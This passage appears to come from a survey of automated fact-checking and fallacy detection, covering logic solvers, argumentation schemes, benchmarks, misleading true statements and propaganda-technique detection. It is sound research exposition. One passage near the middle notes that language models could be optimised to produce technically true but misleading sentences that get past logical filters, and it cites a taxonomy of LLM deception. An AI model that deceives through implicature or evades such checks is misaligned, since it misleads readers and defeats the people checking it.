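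The unemployment post shows what a checker could do instead. Its premise is u(m, t1) ≥ 2·u(m, t0), and its conclusion is that the mayor's policies are destroying jobs. A solver easily finds a counterexample, such as a city where unemployment doubled because its largest employer went bankrupt. The next question is which missing premise would repair the argument, and there are at least three candidates:

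- If unemployment has doubled, the mayor's policies are destroying jobs. This makes the argument valid, but the same trick works for every argument ever made, because "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" always fills the gap.
- Whenever unemployment doubles during a mayor's term, the mayor's policies are the cause. This is a real general claim, and it is false, since mayors also hold office during recessions.
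- Nothing else explains the rise. The author would probably accept this premise, and a fact-checker can investigate it by looking at neighbouring cities, the national trend and recent closures.

The argument becomes a valid process of elimination if we add the third premise and assume that the rise has some cause. The checker should present that premise as something the author still has to defend. Adding it to the accepted facts without saying so would be a version of silent correction, and the checker would approve a bad argument. It also should not call the conclusion false, because the policies may be destroying jobs even though this post gives little reason to think so.

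The philosopher Gerald Massey pointed out in *The Fallacy Behind Fallacies* (1981) that invalidity is harder to establish than validity. Finding one valid form of an argument is enough to show that it is valid, but showing that it is invalid requires ruling out every valid form it might have. A logic-based checker can therefore establish that an argument is valid with a proof based on a faithful translation, but a counterexample may only show that the translation left something out.

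### What makes an argument fallacious

If invalidity isn't enough, a checker needs another standard. Informal logicians, who study arguments in ordinary language, usually assess an argument's content. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, who helped found the field in the 1970s, ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. The unemployment figure is relevant to the accusation and may be acceptable, depending on the statistical series. It is not sufficient, because it doesn't separate the mayor's influence from everything else that happened in the city. These questions fit everyday arguments well, but no fixed rule can determine whether the premises are sufficient.

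In *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation*, the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) use probability to measure how much an argument's premises should change a reasonable person's confidence in its conclusion. This explains why arguments with the same form can differ in strength. "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't" and "this drug is safe because careful trials found no side effects" both argue from a lack of evidence, but only the second is a good argument. Careful trials would probably have found side effects if there were any, while nobody knows what a disproof of ghosts would look like.

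The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If H is the conclusion and E the evidence,

P(H | E) = P(E | H)·P(H) / [P(E | H)·P(H) + P(E | not H)·P(not H)]

Suppose a resident initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the mayor's policies are destroying jobs. In a healthy national economy, the resident might put the chance of unemployment doubling at 30% if the policies are harmful and 10% if they aren't. If unemployment then doubles, the resident's confidence rises from 20% to 43% (0.06 / 0.14). In a deep recession, the chances might be 60% and 50%, because unemployment is rising everywhere, and the resident's confidence rises only to 23% (0.12 / 0.52). A post blaming the mayor for the doubling could have the same words in both cases, so a program that reads only the post can't tell how strong the argument is.

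Hahn and Oaksford's approach can withstand the objection that its numbers are invented. Different residents would choose different numbers, and a checker that published its own would seem more precise than it is. But the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of P(E | H) to P(E | not H), not on the resident's initial belief in H. That ratio is 3 in the healthy economy and 1.2 in the recession, and people who disagree about the mayor may still agree that it is lower in a recession. Another objection is that some fallacies are not about evidence. The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst treat a fallacy as a breach of the rules for a reasonable discussion, and shouting down an opponent breaks those rules whatever its effect on anyone's probabilities.

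In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015), Maarten Boudry, Fabio Paglieri and Massimo Pigliucci doubt that lists of fallacies are much use, because of a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is defined as a form of argument that is always wrong, people hardly ever commit it outside textbooks. If the definition is loose enough to cover what people really say, it also covers many reasonable arguments. Both problems affect software. A solver can identify strictly formal errors with certainty but may find few of them, while a classifier trained on broad labels will find plenty of matches, many of them in reasonable arguments.

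Defenders of fallacy theory can reply that a label is still useful if it prompts the right question. A reader who notices that a post moves from "after" to "because of" hasn't refuted it, but has reason to ask about other causes. This reply concedes that the label doesn't settle whether the argument is bad. It also suggests a different design for a checker, in which the software identifies the type of argument and then presents the questions that matter for that type.

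### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued more than 60 common patterns of everyday argument, which they called argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions that an argument of that type has to survive. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, use the argument from position to know as an example:

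- Source s is in a position to know about a subject that includes the statement p.
- s asserts that p is true.
- Therefore p is true.

The critical questions for an argument that relies on a source's word are whether the source is in a position to know, is honest and reliable, and actually made the claim. Suppose someone posts, "A nurse at the hospital says the emergency ward closes at night, so it does." The argument is deductively invalid, because nurses can be wrong, but it is a good one if she works on that ward, has no record of making things up, and did say it. If she works in a different hospital, the argument fails on the first question, and a checker can report that as the reason.

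The unemployment post comes closest to Walton's argument from correlation to cause. The questions for testing such an argument are whether there really is a correlation, whether it is more than a coincidence, and whether some third factor explains it. The answer to the first depends on whether the city's figures are seasonally adjusted. One mayor and one rise in unemployment can't rule out coincidence. A national recession or the closure of a large employer would be a third factor. A system builder could add the unsatisfactory answers to an argumentation framework as attacks on the original argument.

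*A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Pyon and Ri, 2022) reports that argumentation schemes have been used in legal reasoning, ethics and decision support, but also cites several published objections to the approach. An argument may fit more than one scheme, which is a difficulty for software because the choice of scheme determines which critical questions the software uses to check the argument.

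Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence built a two-stage program around this idea. One model names the scheme, and another answers its critical questions with yes or no. For training data, they had an OpenAI model write 4,000 arguments covering 20 schemes and 100 topics, and experts kept the 3,566 that followed the intended scheme. Experts then answered 4,687 critical questions about half of the arguments. They agreed only moderately on the answers, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

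The best model identified the argumentation schemes of textbook arguments with an F1 of 99.2 out of 100, but it scored only 1.0 out of 100 on arguments from broadcast debates. Merging the 20 schemes into 8 groups and training on some of the debates raised the score to 44.8. People in debates rarely state every premise, so the structure the model had learned to recognise was often missing. For example, one speaker's whole argument was that past successes had to be embedded and therefore there was still work to do.

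Answering the questions was also hard. The best model, a small one trained for the task, scored 73.9 when given background information about the argument. GPT-4 scored about 63 and accepted arguments too readily, answering yes to 53.3% of the critical questions whose correct answer was no. These models are old, and stronger ones with web search should answer factual questions better, such as whether a named person said something. Questions about whether two cases are similar enough will still require judgement.

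A political example shows why the program's output needs careful wording. In Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's example, someone argues that gun owners should pass a background check and receive training, since drivers need a licence and must follow safety rules. The program classifies this as an argument from analogy, which is linked to the question of whether differences between the two cases weaken the comparison. The answer in the example is yes, so the argument counts as potential misinformation. But it is a policy proposal, and any analogy compares things that differ. A platform that published this label would be taking sides in a political dispute. It would be fairer to show readers the question and let them answer it.

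### Disagreement among human judges

Tests of fallacy detectors assume that the correct labels are known. Helwe and colleagues collected figures for agreement between annotators from earlier datasets, and most are only moderate. Annotators of Reddit comments, who looked for one named fallacy at a time, reached an average kappa of 0.515. The figure was 0.79 in a project that looked only for attacks on the person. For annotators marking propaganda techniques in news articles, a similar measure was 0.26 before they discussed their differences and 0.60 afterwards.

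Some of the disagreement is legitimate. Helwe and colleagues give the example of an argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. One reader might call this false causality, because the earlier win doesn't cause the later one. Another might call it oversimplification, because a previous win helps a little but other things matter too. MAFALDA therefore allows several correct labels for a passage, and 65 of its passages have at least two.

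Helwe and colleagues re-labelled 200 texts from earlier collections, which took 130 person-hours. They then tested 13 language models and asked four other people to label 20 of the texts. GPT-3.5, the best of the models, reached an F1 of 0.627 on whether a passage was fallacious and 0.138 on naming the exact type. The four people reached 0.749 and 0.186, and random guessing would score 0.435 and 0.010. GPT-3.5 is now obsolete, but the human scores limit what any test of this kind can show. If careful people rarely agree on the type of fallacy, a program that scores 0.9 has probably learned the habits of one group of annotators.

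Adding a formal proof doesn't remove this problem. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 model set-ups, including GPT-5, on naming the fallacies in 107 items from the climate collection that NL2FOL also used. Each model explained its choice and translated the explanation into Lean, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired any code that failed. Lean accepted the explanations for more than 90% of the labels, but only around 20% of the labels both passed this check and matched the human labels.

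Their example shows why passing is so easy. The model labels "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" a faulty generalisation. Its Lean code assumes that the evidence is vague, that the claim is unspecific, that it draws a broad conclusion, and that anything meeting these conditions is a faulty generalisation. The proof only applies that last assumption to the others. A model could prove any label in the same way, so the proof adds no support for the label.

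The match rate is low partly because the models could give up to three labels per item, while most items have only one human label. Even so, only 52 of GPT-5's 290 labels both passed Lean and matched a human label, so fewer than half of the 107 items received such a label. Huang and colleagues consider many of the mismatches plausible alternative readings. Some may be, but a Lean proof of this kind is not evidence that they are.

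### Good arguments that look like fallacies

A fallacy detector can raise false alarms when sound arguments resemble fallacies. Citing a climatologist and citing a talk-show host on the climate are both appeals to authority, but only the second is fallacious. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, looked for such sound arguments in four widely used test collections. Of the 183 items labelled non-fallacious, 3 were good arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The rest were good arguments of other kinds, off-topic remarks, bare opinions and fragments.

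Singh and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote a good argument on the same topic with the same scheme, and another with a different scheme. Human annotators judged 72 of the same-scheme arguments and confirmed 67 as valid. A classifier trained on fallacies in news comments wrongly flagged as fallacious 16.6% of the non-fallacious items in its own collection, but 58.9% of the new same-scheme arguments.

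The results for the different-scheme arguments explain the gap. The classifier labelled 85.9% of them with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used, and only 0.4% with the fallacy in the original comment. It had learned to recognise an appeal to authority or a slippery slope, but not to judge whether the argument was good. Singh and colleagues warn that 58.9% is not an estimate for a deployed system, because it depends on how the arguments were written. They also found 13 natural examples in the existing collections, and the classifier flagged 7 of them.

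Newer models do better but have the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training on the collections and answered without reasoning step by step, flagged 24.1% of the non-fallacious items and 37.6% of the same-scheme arguments as fallacious. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether each text was fallacious, and not which type of fallacy it contained, Sonnet 5 flagged the non-fallacious items more often than the same-scheme arguments. Builders therefore have to measure false alarms with the exact prompt the checker will use.

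Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition for argument-analysis software, tested systems on Reddit comments. It made the test harder by choosing non-fallacious comments whose reasoning resembled a particular fallacy. In the results published in July (Touché, 2026), the best system caught 78.3% of the fallacies and correctly cleared 83.1% of the other comments, for an F1 of 0.807. The next best reached 0.751. If 100 of 1,000 comments were fallacious, the best system would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 152, so about 34% of its flags would be right. It might do better on a live platform, where many comments look nothing like a fallacy, but a platform also has sarcasm, in-jokes and topics that the test didn't cover.

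Touché also offered a second version of the comments, which the organisers had rewritten with knowledge of the correct labels, and systems scored up to 0.957 on it. In one example, a person complains about two unreliable Hondas and calls the brand overrated. The rewritten version adds that two cars are all the proof anyone needs and that every Honda ever made is the same. A simple program that only weighs which words occur scored 0.884 on the rewritten comments, which suggests that the rewriting gave away much of the answer. When comparing products, it therefore matters which version a quoted score comes from.

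### Finding and rewriting fallacies in debates

DISPUTool, a public website for analysing political debates, detects fallacies and proposes corrected arguments. Goffredo, Dore and colleagues (2025), in *DISPUTool 3.0*, built it on 44 televised debates between US presidential candidates from 1960 to 2020. One model marks claims and premises, and another predicts whether one statement supports or attacks another. A third finds six kinds of fallacy: personal attacks, appeals to emotion, appeals to authority, slippery slopes, false causes and slogans. This third model's average F1 across the six types was 0.74. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, then rewrites each fallacious passage.

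*Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on US presidential debates that supplied audio as well as text. Emotional appeals make up 58% of the fallacies in the debate data, and false causes only 7%. Audio could help with appeals to emotion, where tone of voice matters, but it is unlikely to reveal whether one event caused another.

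The data for rewriting is even more one-sided. Of its 747 passages with corrected versions, 56% are examples of loaded language and 20% of flag-waving. None is an example of a false cause, a slippery slope or a personal attack, although the tool detects all three. Goffredo and colleagues warn that the model may fail on fallacies outside its training data. Seventeen volunteers rated 15 arguments rewritten by the best models tested, giving them an average of 4.17 out of 5 for suitability and 3.76 for how convincing the logic was.

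One of their examples shows how a rewrite can go wrong. A candidate said that "there's been a lot of very divisive, dark things said about Muslims", which the tool treats as an appeal to emotion. The rewritten version is "Numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern." This is calmer, but it adds a claim about what the statements caused. It is also doubtful that the original was a fallacy, because a candidate can be right to describe hostile remarks as dark. A rewrite therefore needs to be checked for added or lost claims, just as a translation into logic does.

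The unemployment post would be harder to repair, since its fault is in the reasoning. A careful rewrite might say, "Unemployment has doubled since the mayor took office, and her policies may be one of the causes." That is fair, but the author may not agree that it is what they meant. Deleting the accusation leaves "Unemployment has doubled since the mayor took office." A solver can prove that sentence from the unadjusted figures, and it contains no inference to criticise, but many readers will still conclude that the mayor is to blame.

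## Handling statements that are true but misleading

Suppose the national unemployment rate went from 2.0% to 4.1% while the city's unadjusted rate went from 2.1% to 4.3%. The two rates rose by nearly the same amount, 2.1 points nationally and 2.2 in the city. With its accusation removed, the post ("Unemployment has doubled since the mayor took office") is still true, but many readers will think that something went wrong in this city in particular.

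Giving the solver the national figures does not help, since extra premises never undo a proof.

### Why readers infer more than a sentence states

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice explained implicature by what people expect of one another in conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker is truthful, relevant and gives enough information, and they infer whatever makes a remark fit those expectations. If someone mentions the mayor in a sentence about unemployment, listeners will probably infer that she had something to do with it.

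Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "Unemployment has doubled since the mayor took office, as it has across the country" is consistent, while "Unemployment has doubled since the mayor took office, but it hasn't risen" is contradictory because doubling entails a rise. A solver can tell an implicature from an entailment by checking whether the claim and the denial of the suggestion can both be true.

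Even the word "and" can carry an implicature. Chan and colleagues give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers usually assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. The logical symbol for "and" expresses neither order nor cause, so the formula is true even if John had decided weeks before the fight.

In selective context, a speaker states a true fact but leaves out another that would change how people interpret it. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) describes a politician who boasts that unemployment is at a 50-year low. The figure is accurate, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count.

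A true statement can mislead because it omits a date. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. He did so in 2012, but people who read the claim during the war that began in 2022 may take it for a wartime gesture. The same sentence would not have misled anyone in 2012, so a verdict on what a statement implies can become outdated even if the facts stay the same.

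### How much this content matters

According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. Seven of the nine ballots were for Trump, so a solver would easily prove "mostly", but the headline left out the total.

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how much harm such content does. Its randomised experiments tested 130 headlines about COVID-19 vaccines on 18,725 participants, who then stated whether they intended to get vaccinated. Other people rated the same headlines, and the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The paper used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that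 circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine rollout, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that flagged falsehoods did more harm per view than unflagged vaccine-sceptical links, but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. In total, the unflagged links reduced intentions to vaccinate 46 times as much. One mainstream headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts together. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was responsible.

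The unflagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, and about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without them. These estimates are extrapolated from survey answers people gave after reading headlines, so the 3 million is a rough figure. The data also left out posts without links. Flagged posts may have had few views partly because Facebook reduced the reach of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Some of the headlines classed as "vaccine-sceptical" may have reported a real risk fairly and misled no one. Even if the estimated ratio of the unflagged links' effect to the flagged links' effect is ten times too high, a checker that tests only literal truth would miss most of the total effect.

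### How a sound conclusion can mislead

Chan and colleagues argue that true but misleading statements are a built-in limit of logic-based checking, because people take a proved claim and draw conclusions that its premises don't support. They start with one accepted fact, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%".

Someone then posts, "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." With E for the claim about the other countries, this is F ∨ E, which the solver proves from F in one step by disjunction introduction. Readers infer that tariffs might go up for the other countries, because people tend to take "A or B" to mean that either could be true. The premise doesn't support that inference. The post also leaves out that the country is France, which readers would expect someone who knew the facts to say.

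Another post reads, "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." With R for "interest rates decrease" and F for the tariff increase, the formula is ¬R → F. In first-order logic, an "if" statement is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. F is true, so the solver proves the statement true. But readers commonly take "if" to mean "only if", which linguists call conditional perfection, and infer R → ¬F, that a cut in interest rates would prevent the tariff increase, although it is coming either way.

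The same definition of "if" causes a worse problem, because a statement whose "if" part is false counts as true whatever comes after "then". From F, a solver can prove "If tariffs for France will not go up 10%, our domestic market will be flooded with French goods." It could also prove the sentence with any other ending. Political posts often make such claims, for example "If the mayor had not raised taxes, the city would be bankrupt." Once the accepted facts include the tax rise, a checker that translates this as an ordinary logical "if" will approve it without any evidence about the city's finances. Logicians have other systems for statements about what would have happened, and a checker should use one or decline to judge such claims.

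### Checking what readers would infer

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy they call claim expansion. A language model lists inferences people are likely to draw from a claim, including illogical ones. The solver then tests each inference against the accepted facts, and the claim's score is the share it can prove. The length of the list can depend on the claim's importance and the computing budget.

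Here is how that might go for "Unemployment has doubled since the mayor took office", with the city and national figures as premises.

| Inference a reader might draw | Solver's answer |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is higher than when she took office | Proved |
| It rose much more here than in the country as a whole | Refuted, if "much more" means at least half a point |
| Her policies caused the rise | Undetermined |
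| With a different mayor, it would not have doubled | Undetermined, if the translation is faithful |

The solver proves one of the four inferences, so the score is 0.25. The language model could easily mistranslate the inference in the last row as an ordinary "if" statement ("if someone else is mayor, unemployment has not doubled"). Because the "if" part is false, the solver would prove the statement and the score would rise to 0.5. Claim expansion therefore depends on faithful translation even more than a plain check does, because it involves more sentences and they are harder to translate.

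The score also depends on which inferences the model lists. If it adds three trivial ones, such as that the city has a mayor, the score goes from 1/4 to 4/7. Chan and colleagues suggest dropping inferences the model has little confidence in, or giving them less weight. If its confidence in the four rows is 0.95, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, dropping everything below 0.7 gives a score of 0.5, while weighting by confidence gives 0.95/2.85, or 0.33. Reporting which inference failed, in this case the comparison with the rest of the country, would be more useful than publishing any of these scores.

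### Objections and weak points

Chan and colleagues argue that keeping the solver's verdict and adding a second criterion wouldn't work. If a claim had to pass both tests, the checker would reject reasonable statements. For example, when a database says that the US Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by half a point, people sensibly infer that it may not, although this doesn't follow in the standard logic of possibility. If passing either test were enough, the checker would accept the misleading tariff claims. But claim expansion has a similar fault. Given the accurate claim that the Federal Reserve may raise rates, the model would list "it may not", the solver would fail to prove it, and an honest statement would lose points.

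Another objection is that liars prefer blunt assertions to sentences built from "or" and "if". Chan and colleagues answer that developers could optimise language models to produce technically true sentences that get past logical filters. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, already has a category for true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. The objection weakens the tariff examples, some of which nobody would naturally say, but not the unemployment claim or the ballots headline, which mislead without such words.

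Chan and colleagues also doubt that showing people the proof would solve the problem. Many won't read it, and a proof of the literal claim contains nothing about what the claim suggests. People who ask a language model to interpret the proof are again relying on the model.

Their position paper reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how often claim expansion would catch a misleading claim or penalise a fair one. The hardest question is who decides what readers infer. The mayor's supporters and opponents will infer different things from the same sentence, but the system uses the language model's list of inferences without consulting either group. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may invent irrelevant inferences or add prejudiced ones. Given "Crime has risen in the harbour district", for example, it might add a conclusion about immigrants that few readers would draw.

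A developer could check a model's list of what claims imply by showing a few hundred claims to a varied group of readers and comparing the list with what they conclude. Allen, Watts and Rand found that people's ratings of what headlines suggested predicted the headlines' effects. Chan and colleagues advise against training models to reason strictly by formal logic, since that could make them worse at recognizing what people infer. The model that translates claims into logic needs that strictness, so a developer may want separate models for translating claims and identifying what they imply.

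### Tests on misleading claims

The closest tested relative of claim expansion is TRACER, by Tang, Wang and Tung, which uses language models throughout and no solver. It re-examines the verdict of an existing fact-checking program in several steps:

1. It separates the evidence that the claim mentions from the evidence that it leaves out.
2. It infers the message the claim is meant to convey.
3. It lists assumptions that the message depends on, and asks whether the message would become less likely if each assumption were false.
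4. It searches the omitted evidence for anything that bears on the assumptions that matter, and revises the verdict if necessary.

The original program rated as true a claim that utility bills were higher under the Obama economy. TRACER inferred that the claim was meant to blame Obama's policies, found evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

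The test used 2,000 claims from a collection of 14,994 gathered from PolitiFact. The table shows how well each method identified the half-true claims, as percentages. HiSS splits a claim into smaller ones and checks each.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | 18.2 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45.0 | 63.8 | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 48.5 | 79.3 | 60.2 |
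| HiSS | 53.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3 | 66.8 | 60.5 |

ProgramFC, which turns a claim into a list of literal checks, found about 7% of the half-truths. Inferring the intended message accounted for a good part of TRACER's gain, and adding only that step to HiSS raised its F1 from 44.4 to 50.9. Roughly half of the half-true verdicts were still wrong, however. Only 93 of the 2,000 test claims were true, so the share of half-true verdicts that are wrong would probably be larger on a platform with far more true statements.

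TRACER was trained on intended messages that GPT-4o mini extracted from PolitiFact's rulings, so PolitiFact in effect decides what readers are taken to infer. Two people reviewed 100 of these messages and largely agreed with the automatic quality check, but a message counted as plausible if it merely didn't contradict the claim. That is a much weaker standard than showing that readers infer the message from the claim.

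Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether language models will say that evidence points both ways. AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, has a label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. On 150 claims with that label, four individual models gave a one-sided verdict 21% to 48% of the time, and a panel of three did so 18.7% of the time. The instructions explained the label in detail, gave three examples and forbade one-sided verdicts in such cases. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, the panel answered "refuted" with 96% confidence, although the evidence included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods.

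When Xu asked whether the evidence had two sides as a separate question, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. A builder should therefore ask that question on its own before asking for a verdict, though none of the remedies Xu tried removed the problem. Xu cautions that nobody has established how reliable the "conflicting" labels are.

RADAR, a system by Tang, Zhang and colleagues, has models debate a claim. One plays a politician who builds the best case for it, another plays a scientist who looks for missing context, and a third judges the debate. Using GPT-4o mini and 20 retrieved passages per claim, RADAR reached an F1 of 56.5 on PolitiFact's half-truths, while two rival systems scored 34.1 and 39.7. It rated the Klitschko claim half-true, whereas a single model and a debate between models cast simply as advocate and critic both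 rated it true. However, its F1 was only 23.8 on AVeriTeC's cherry-picking label, and the scientist's objections sometimes led it to rate true claims half-true.

These systems ran on models that are now obsolete, and current models may do considerably better, but the researchers' review of 50 of RADAR's mistakes is still useful for designing a checker. In 28 of them, the system had failed to enforce a number, date or population that the claim stated outright, such as a percentage range or a restricted group. A solver enforces those limits once they are in the formula, so a checker could leave them to the solver and use the debate only to look for what the claim omits.

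## Detecting propaganda and harmful rhetoric

The unemployment post and the fire chief's announcement both make claims that a checker can translate into logic. Another invented post, "The parasites in city hall are killing this town", depends almost entirely on its wording for its effect. It insults people and suggests they are dangerous, but it contains very little that a fact-checker could look up.

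### Marking spans and naming techniques

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American group of the 1930s, defined propaganda as expression "deliberately designed to influence" others toward predetermined ends. Because intent is hard to prove, *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) recommends looking for specific techniques in the language, which also shows readers why a passage was flagged.

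*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) compiled 18 propaganda techniques from older lists. Professional annotators marked every passage that used one of them in 451 news articles. Of the 7,485 passages they marked, 2,547 were loaded language, 1,294 were name-calling, and only 15 were straw man arguments, which attack a distorted version of an opponent's view. The list leaves out techniques that a reader can't recognise from the article alone, such as card stacking, the selective presentation of facts. Tests based on this list therefore do not measure whether a program notices misleading omissions.

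*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) used these articles and some new ones in a competition for language software. In the span identification subtask, a program had to mark the spans of an article that used any technique. In the technique classification subtask, it had to name the technique in a span that people had already marked. The organisers merged or dropped the rarest techniques, which left 14. Later competitions in the same series covered memes and news in several languages, with up to 23 techniques.

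Programs get partial credit for spans that overlap with the annotators' spans. Suppose the annotators mark "parasites" (9 characters) as name-calling, and a program gives the same label to "The parasites in city hall" (26 characters). The program's span covers all of the annotators' span, so its recall is 1. Only 9 of its 26 characters are in the annotators' span, so its precision is 0.35 and its F1 is 0.51.

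Propaganda detection scores are hard to compare when they come from different subtasks. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2025) report an F1 of at most 0.16 for GPT-4 on six techniques, compared with 0.67 for an older specialised model. The older model's score probably comes from a subtask in which people had already marked the spans containing propaganda, whereas GPT-4 had to find them itself.

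### Scores of newer models

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on English and Arabic texts labelled with 23 techniques. On the English sentences, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F1 of about 0.66 at detecting whether a sentence used any technique, where always answering "no" would score 0.42. When the task was both to mark the span and to name the technique, they scored between 0.18 and 0.22, while small models trained for the task reached about 0.25.

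In *Unmasking Propaganda*, Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026) set an easier version of the task, asking models which techniques occurred anywhere in an article. In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) set a harder one, in which models reasoned about an article and then marked the exact spans. The table compares F1 scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash on whole articles, a small trained model on single sentences, and Mistral Small on exact spans.

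| Technique | Anywhere in an article (Creanga and colleagues) | In a sentence (Kmainasi and colleagues) | Exact span (Afroz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Name-calling | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Doubt | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Causal oversimplification | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

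The high scores for whole articles are less impressive than they look, because loaded language appeared six or seven times per article in the original collection. A program that always answered "yes" would probably score well. Asking a model for explanations can also make it flag too much. When Creanga and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain its choices, its recall rose from 71% to 95%, but precision fell from 54% to 37%.

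Human annotators often disagree as well. In the 2019 project, annotators reached an agreement of only 0.26 before they discussed their differences. Most of the disagreement arose because one annotator overlooked something the other had marked. Afroz and colleagues measured the overlap between their annotators' spans at 0.63, on a small sample that included deliberately difficult cases. Their best system scored 0.36 on a similar measure, well below the human score.

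People agree much more about whole articles than about individual spans. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), annotators who judged whether each of 200 articles was propaganda reached kappas of 0.81 and 0.85. The disagreement about spans is awkward for anyone building a checker, because readers would use the spans to verify the judgement about the article.

### What a solver can do with each technique

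The 18 techniques differ widely in how much material a solver can use. The table groups them by what they usually contain, with shares from the 2019 counts. The grouping is approximate because a single passage can contain an insult, a claim and a bad argument.

| What the passage usually contains | Techniques | Share of marked spans |
|---|---|---|
| A bad argument | Causal oversimplification, appeal to authority, false dilemma, whataboutism, guilt by association with a hated group, red herring, bandwagon, straw man | 10% |
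| A claim that evidence could refute | Exaggeration or minimisation, appeal to fear or prejudice | 13% |
| No checkable claim | Loaded language, name-calling, repetition, doubt, flag-waving, slogans, clichés that end discussion, deliberate vagueness | 77% |

Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, similarly describe slogans and manipulative wording as not being arguments.

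A solver needs help even with the bad arguments. One of the 2019 examples of a false dilemma is that you must be a Republican or a Democrat, and you are not a Democrat, so you must be a Republican. A solver will prove this argument valid. The fault is in the premise that there are only two options, which a checker can refute by finding one voter who belongs to neither party.

Whataboutism is answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy. If the mayor criticises a charity's accounts and the charity replies, "What about her own expenses?", a checker may be able to investigate her expenses. The solver can also show that facts about her expenses entail nothing about the charity's accounts. But the reply might be reasonable if the discussion is about whether the mayor is fit to audit anyone, so somebody has to decide what the discussion is about.

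Straw man arguments are better suited to logic if the checker has the opponent's original words. Suppose the mayor proposes closing one of five libraries and a critic attacks her plan to close the libraries. If L(x) means that x is one of the libraries, the mayor's plan is ∃x (L(x) ∧ Close(x)), and the critic's version is ∀x (L(x) → Close(x)). A solver can show that the first formula does not entail the second. But models seldom find such passages for the solver to check. Piskorski and colleagues report that straw man arguments and whataboutism were among the hardest techniques for their annotators, because spotting them requires keeping track of the earlier debate.

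### What the translation drops

A literal translation of the post about city hall is:

∀x (WorksInCityHall(x) ∧ Parasite(x) → Killing(x, town))

This formula means "everyone in city hall who is a parasite is killing the town". If somebody adds the true premise that nobody in city hall is a biological parasite, no one meets the condition, so the solver will prove the formula and the checker will approve the post.

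A more sensible translation takes "parasites" as an insult and "killing" as a metaphor:

∀x (WorksInCityHall(x) → Harms(x, town))

The sentence "Everyone who works in city hall is doing the town harm" has the same formula as the post calling them parasites. Someone could define harm and look for evidence, but the formula leaves out the comparison of people to vermin, which is why anyone would report the post. Keeping the predicate Parasite does not restore the comparison, because a solver treats predicate names as arbitrary labels. Replacing Parasite with P17 throughout would not change its results.

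### Applying a written rule to a post

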